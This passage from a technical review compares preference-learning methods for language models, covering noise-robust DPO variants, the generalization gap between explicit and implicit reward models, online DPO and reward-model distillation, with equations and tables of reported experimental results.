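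The paper's own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L-\varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The subtraction makes the loss correct on average. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10% and the policy's implicit reward favors the truly better answer by 1. The DPO loss on the correct label is 0.31. The rDPO loss is 0.19 if the recorded label is correct and 1.44 if it is flipped. Since 90% of labels are correct, the rDPO loss also averages 0.31.

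The two corrections have opposite effects on the unbounded gap. cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the weight of each update, so the weight reaches zero at a finite gap. rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight, so the weight never reaches zero. On a pair with one label, rDPO therefore widens the gap faster than DPO. The table gives the log-probability gap that minimizes each loss when $\beta$ or $\tau$ is 0.1 and the assumed flip rate is 10%.

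| Loss | Seven wins in ten | One win in one |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.5 | Infinite |
| cDPO | 6.6 | 22 |
| rDPO | 11 | Infinite |
| IPO | 2 | 5 |

rDPO therefore depends on having many comparisons whose errors average out. The theory in Chowdhury and colleagues implies that it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% of labels flipped, 6.25 times with 30%, and 25 times with 40%.

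The researchers tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which went up to about 1. They trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear winner and flipped 40% of the labels.

| Method | Average reward after training |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
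| PPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.78 |
| PPO, smoothed reward-model loss | 0.87 |
| PPO, rDPO-style reward-model loss | 0.94 |

The losses with finite targets, cDPO and IPO, did worse than plain DPO, while rDPO, whose gap is unbounded, did as well with flipped labels as without them. In this test, wrong labels mattered more than exaggerated gaps. The task suits rDPO because the researchers gave it the true flip rate, and because one simple feature, the tone of the review, determines the reward in every pair.

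The PPO results show that flipped labels also harm a separate reward model, and that the same correction helps. PPO ended with a lower reward than DPO, but DPO's average fell to 0.72 partway through training before recovering, so which method scores higher depends on when training stops.

### Ambiguous pairs and clear ones

Labels can also be unreliable when neither answer is clearly better. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, using 16,384 training comparisons between two actions. In 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they redrew each action's probability of winning so that it lay between 40% and 60%. As the share of these ambiguous comparisons rose, following the trained model lost more reward, and the results varied more from run to run. The researchers suggest filtering out ambiguous pairs, but they didn't test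 that or any other remedy.

They also prove that clear preferences help a model choose well. If preferences aren't assumed to be clear, cutting the squared error of the learned rewards by a factor of 1,000 lowers the upper bound on lost reward by a factor of only 10. In the limit where the best action always wins by a wide margin, the bound falls by the full factor of 1,000.

Clear preferences help here, even though one-sided labels cause infinite gaps, because the theorem concerns which action the model ranks first, and an exaggerated gap doesn't change that. The paper also assumes that true rewards are bounded and that judges compare every pair of actions often enough. The guarantee fails if they rarely compare some actions, as in the example with a single comparison.

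### Corrections for individual labels

cDPO and rDPO apply the same correction to every label. Newer methods try to identify the labels that are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair. A pair with a probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the method can train on the opposite label. *CompassDPO* (2026) instead weakens updates that conflict with the policy's current ranking of the two answers. Its experiments flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. All the methods got worse as the flip rate rose. cDPO and rDPO declined more slowly than DPO but still lost noticeable ground at the higher rates, and the new method did best throughout.

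*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports the most recent test. Its method, RW-DPO, first trains a policy with ordinary DPO and then gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. Labels that match the policy's ranking keep a weight of 1. The more strongly the policy's ranking contradicts a label, the lower the label's weight. A label with a weight of one half has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 trains the policy toward the opposite preference.

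They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 19,852 comparisons. A reward model then compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two did equally well. They also tested PLC-DPO, an earlier method that mixes each label with its opposite by a fixed formula, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate.

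| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two methods that treat labels individually performed no worse as the flip rate rose, but they may not have done so by finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, and also of 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO corrected flipped labels no more than the others, yet it did just as well. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers flipped no labels. This may be because the original labels contain errors, or because both methods reduce overfitting in a way that has little to do with wrong labels. Softening every label equally is not enough to get these results,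 since cDPO does that and came last.

The same paper proves that no such method can reliably detect whether a single label was flipped, even given the true reward gap. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong 27% of the time when the gap is 1, and 12% of the time when it is 2. Methods that rely on the policy's disagreement with a label can also miss wrong labels that the policy has memorized, because it no longer disagrees with them.

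### Which remedies restore the advantage of comparisons

The argument for comparisons was that they contain fewer errors for a model to fit. Label smoothing and IPO give comparisons a finite target, which ratings already had, but they don't make the labels more accurate. When many labels were flipped at random, both methods did worse than plain DPO on film reviews, and smoothing also did worse in the 2026 test, although *CompassDPO* found that it helped. rDPO comes closer to restoring the advantage of comparisons when errors are random and the developer knows how common they are. The evidence is strongest for iterative smoothing in reward models and for individual weights in DPO, though the DPO evidence comes from one small model and an AI judge. None of these experiments included a model trained on ratings, so they didn't directly test whether a repaired comparison loss does better than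 squared error.

Errors that the judges share are harder to repair. In a simulation, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu flipped labels based on a feature of the answers unrelated to quality, much as judges might favor a confident tone. They then measured the angle between the learned and true directions of preference. The smaller this angle, the better the model ranks answers. It was 0.591 with DPO and 0.566 with RW-DPO, the best method they tried, compared with 0.153 with the correct labels.

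## Why a separate reward model may generalize better

DPO and explicit reward modeling minimize the same loss, so with either method a single judgment can push the scores of two answers apart without limit. The methods can still differ on answers that no judge compared. Several experiments have found that an explicit reward model ranks such answers more accurately than the implicit reward of a policy trained on the same comparisons. If so, a developer who drops the reward model removes something the policy could exploit, but also loses the more accurate ranking of those answers.

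### A gap that appears on other datasets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) both ways on three datasets. People compared the chatbot answers in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. The researchers measured how often each reward ranked the preferred answer higher, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three models.

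| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On the same dataset, the explicit reward model won 52% of the experiments, which is about chance. On other datasets it won 95%. It also did better in two further tests that each changed one thing. In the first, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the answers. Across all five settings, the implicit reward lost 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

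Lin and colleagues say the two rewards fit the training data about equally well, but their evidence is accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. They also used that accuracy to choose the training settings, which were one pass over the data for the explicit model and two slower passes for DPO. The extra pass may have contributed to the gap.

There were exceptions when Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward scored about one point higher than the explicit model on two of the other datasets, and 60.1% against 56.3% on RewardBench. With the other two training sets, the explicit model scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench.

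### New wording and new subjects

Yong Lin then worked with Noam Razin and others on *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which tests changes of wording and changes of subject separately. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then tested them on its held-out answers, on paraphrases and translations of those answers, and on mathematics and code. They repeated the experiment with RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics solutions, using RewardBench's mathematics problems for the change of wording and chat and code as the new subjects.

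| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model whenever the wording changed, and after training on mathematics it did no better than chance. But after training on chat, it was 10 points better at judging mathematics and code, so the explicit reward model doesn't generalize better in every case.

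These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues found a gap of about 2 points on UltraFeedback's held-out pairs, while Razin's group found one of almost 11. Razin's group trained until the models fitted nearly every training pair, whereas the earlier study stopped after one or two passes, so long training may hurt the implicit reward more. The result for new subjects conflicts more directly with the 2024 study, in which Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback got 83% of RewardBench's reasoning tasks right with an explicit reward and 72% with an implicit one.

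### Why exact tokens matter

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its *hidden representation*, in which texts with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. An explicit reward model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If only those weights change, one training step on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the reward of any other answer $y$ in proportion to

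$$\langle h_y,\; h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the representation and the brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding them up. Suppose "Yes" has the representation (1, 0), "No" has (−1, 0), "Sure" has (0.9, 0.1) and "Never" has (−0.9, 0.1). After a step on a comparison in which "Yes" beat "No", the reward of "Sure" rises by 1.8 units and that of "Never" falls by 1.8, although neither word was in the data.

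The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). The same comparison raises the score for "Yes" and lowers the score for "No". It doesn't change the scores for "Sure" and "Never", so their log-probabilities shift by equal amounts and their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward trained this way on one-token answers ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, however long it trains.

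With longer answers, the update can even have the opposite of its intended effect. Words that are likely in the same place compete for probability, so training that raises the probability of one way of agreeing may lower that of another. To test this, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. The test is extreme because every prompt used the same eight answers, so a model could learn them by their wording alone. Unlike the proof, though, this test and the experiments on UltraFeedback and RewardMATH trained all the weights.

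### Is judging easier than generating?

An older explanation is that a reward model only has to recognize a good answer, while a policy has to produce one. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective. It attributes this to the way DPO adjusts token probabilities over a large vocabulary in which most tokens are rare. It reports that the implicit reward improves when the step that converts a model's raw token scores into probabilities is removed. In the formulas of Razin and colleagues, this change would stop tokens from competing for probability, but "Sure" still wouldn't benefit from a comparison won by "Yes".

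If DPO needs more capacity, a small policy trained with it should underfit. Underfitting is a different failure from learning the errors in the labels, and a larger model could fix it.

Razin and colleagues tested the older explanation on a task where generating a correct answer is much harder than judging one. The task uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit reward in 98.0%, although the policy behind the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

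A policy can learn to rank answers correctly while still rarely generating correct ones, because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without making correct answers more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before. If the reference policy finds a correct route once in $10^{20}$ attempts, a policy trained to a margin of 1 with $\beta$ at 0.1 may still need more than $10^{15}$ attempts. The difficulty of generating correct answers therefore can't by itself explain why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately, though Razin and colleagues accept that it may explain why DPO produces worse policies.

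### Why a detour through a reward model might help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make that second argument. They start from the fact that, by the data-processing inequality, neither a reward model trained on comparisons nor new answers sampled from the policy can add information about people's preferences. They prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if training is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy can represent the ideal solution.

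In practice the results differed. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with ordinary DPO and with *online DPO*. In online DPO, the policy writes 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new training pair. The reward model starts from the same checkpoint as the policy and learns from the same human comparisons. Both versions use the same loss and settings. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o judged each policy's summaries better than human-written ones.

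| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the initial policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the rule for judging summaries is simpler than the rule for writing them, and that neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule for judging, reinforcement learning searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all policies. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better.

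Their hypothesis also predicts that the gain should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. They first tested this with two-word summaries, where online DPO improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online DPO brought no gain in this test, although another pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly.

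The results of both tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the existing pairs cover a larger share of what the policy writes. If a reward model can't infer the reference text for each post, it may rank new summaries too poorly to help.

### What the theory says about capacity

The equivalence proof assumes that neither model lacks capacity. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop this assumption but still allow unlimited data and perfect training. Which method wins then depends on which model is too limited to represent the truth:

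| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Equal |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO |
| Too limited | Too limited | Equal if both can represent the same rewards, otherwise either |

In the second and third rows, the favored method never does worse and sometimes does better. Online DPO can't eliminate the difference in the second row. In the last row, online DPO can outperform both methods when the two models can represent the same rewards.

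Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token according to where it might lead. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and an answer can begin with A or B. After A, the reference policy is equally likely to finish with a reward of 2 or 0. After B, the reward is always 1. The average reward is the same, yet the best policy raises the probability of A relative to B by a factor of 1.54, because it can favor the better ending after A. To get the first token right, the policy therefore has to account for how the reference policy tends to continue. But developers sometimes use a reward model far smaller than the policy, which makes the third row possible too. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

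Limited data add another consideration. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities depend in the same way on $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the features, the reward lost through estimation error is

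$$\text{RLHF:}\;\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad \text{DPO:}\;\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can change. With a million comparisons, 100 features in each model and $\beta$ at 0.1, the formulas give an error of 0.01 for RLHF and 0.001 for DPO. If the policy needs 10,000 features, DPO's error rises to 0.1 and RLHF's stays the same. DPO's error falls faster with more data, but in this case it would match RLHF's only at 100 million comparisons.

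If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. Lowering $\beta$ can shrink DPO's additional error, but it also increases DPO's estimation error. This agrees with the third row of the table, where a limited reward model favors DPO.

Language models don't have a fixed list of features, so nobody can determine $d_R$ and $d_P$ directly. The simplified setting of Razin and colleagues, where training changes only the last layer, suggests how much the two could differ. With a representation of 2,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an explicit reward model learns 2,000 weights and an implicit one 100 million. But when training changes the whole network, the two models have nearly the same number of weights.

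Shi and colleagues show that the methods can differ even when both models are adequate. In their example, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this, so its error after $n$ comparisons is at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO mixes the reward with the policy's own structure, which hides the simple pattern, and its error is at least about $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.03 for the reward model and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants. But $d/n$ falls faster as $n$ grows, and beyond about 1.1 million comparisons the bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model. Razin and colleagues object that the example relies on unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward.

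When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the Reddit summary dataset, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO, so the gap didn't close with more data. They suggest that even the whole dataset is too small for offline DPO to catch up. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the lead is only about 6 points in the later version of the paper.

### Fresh answers or a better judge?

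Online DPO differs from DPO in two ways: it uses an explicit reward model, and it trains on the policy's own new answers. The new answers might account for the gain. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and others that attributed the gain to them after rejecting other explanations. They also cite a proof by Song and others that DPO needs preference data with broader coverage than online methods do, because without that coverage DPO can't stay close to the reference policy. Sampling new answers provides some of the coverage the dataset lacks.

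Swamy and colleagues doubt that new answers are useful in themselves, since a reward model trained on the old data labels them. When they nearly tripled the training set by generating and ranking summaries of additional posts, the win rate barely rose. This is evidence against the idea that more data alone helps, but the original posts may already have supplied enough new summaries.

Another of their experiments supports the opposing view more than they acknowledge. In the main experiment, humans compared summaries from many models. The researchers built a second dataset in which the initial policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO from the initial policy then did only about as well as ordinary DPO. Both methods now trained on summaries from the same policy, and a learned reward model gave no advantage over the original labels. The change of judge may also matter,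 because GPT-4o both labeled this dataset and measured the win rates. Online DPO that started from the DPO policy still improved on that policy, as one would expect if summaries from the improved policy were useful.

Lin and colleagues ran the test that best separates the two factors. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then generated eight answers to each new prompt and trained on the best and worst. They ranked the answers with either an explicit reward model or the DPO policy's own implicit reward. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

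| Judge of the new answers | After DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

New answers ranked by the implicit reward added 1.0 point, while the same procedure with an explicit judge added 3.8, so new answers alone brought roughly a quarter of the gain. The exact share means little because the test covers one small model on one benchmark, but a policy evidently gains less from new answers when it judges them itself.

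### Training a policy to match a reward model

A developer can also keep the reward model and do without new answers. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first train an explicit reward model $r$ on the comparisons. They then train the policy so that its implicit reward $\hat r$ has the same gaps, by minimizing

$$\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-[\,r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\,]\big)^2.$$

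If the reward model scores two answers 1.8 and 1.0, the target gap is 0.8. The target is finite, as in IPO, but IPO uses the same target for every single-vote pair, while here the target is larger when one answer is more clearly better. The loss needs no label, so it works on any two answers to a prompt. The developer can score all the answers in advance, which takes much less compute than generating text during training.

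The method lets researchers regularize the reward model before the policy learns from it, for example by stopping its training early or smoothing its labels. Fisch and colleagues prove that matching the reward gaps gives the same policy as RLHF if the set of answers is diverse enough. With too few answers, the policy can still shift probability to answers outside the data, much as in DPO.

The policy also learns the reward model's mistakes. To limit this, the researchers use several reward models that all fit the comparisons reasonably well, and maximize the policy's improvement under whichever model scores that improvement lowest. An answer that only one model scores highly then gets little reward. They show that this amounts to adding another KL penalty to the loss.

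This cautious version did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the preference data were biased. On unbiased data, distillation only matched earlier direct methods. That fits the results with online DPO, where gains were largest when an explicit reward model ranked answers the policy had just generated. A policy that learns from a fixed set of answers still has to generalize from their exact tokens, even if an explicit reward model supplies the targets.
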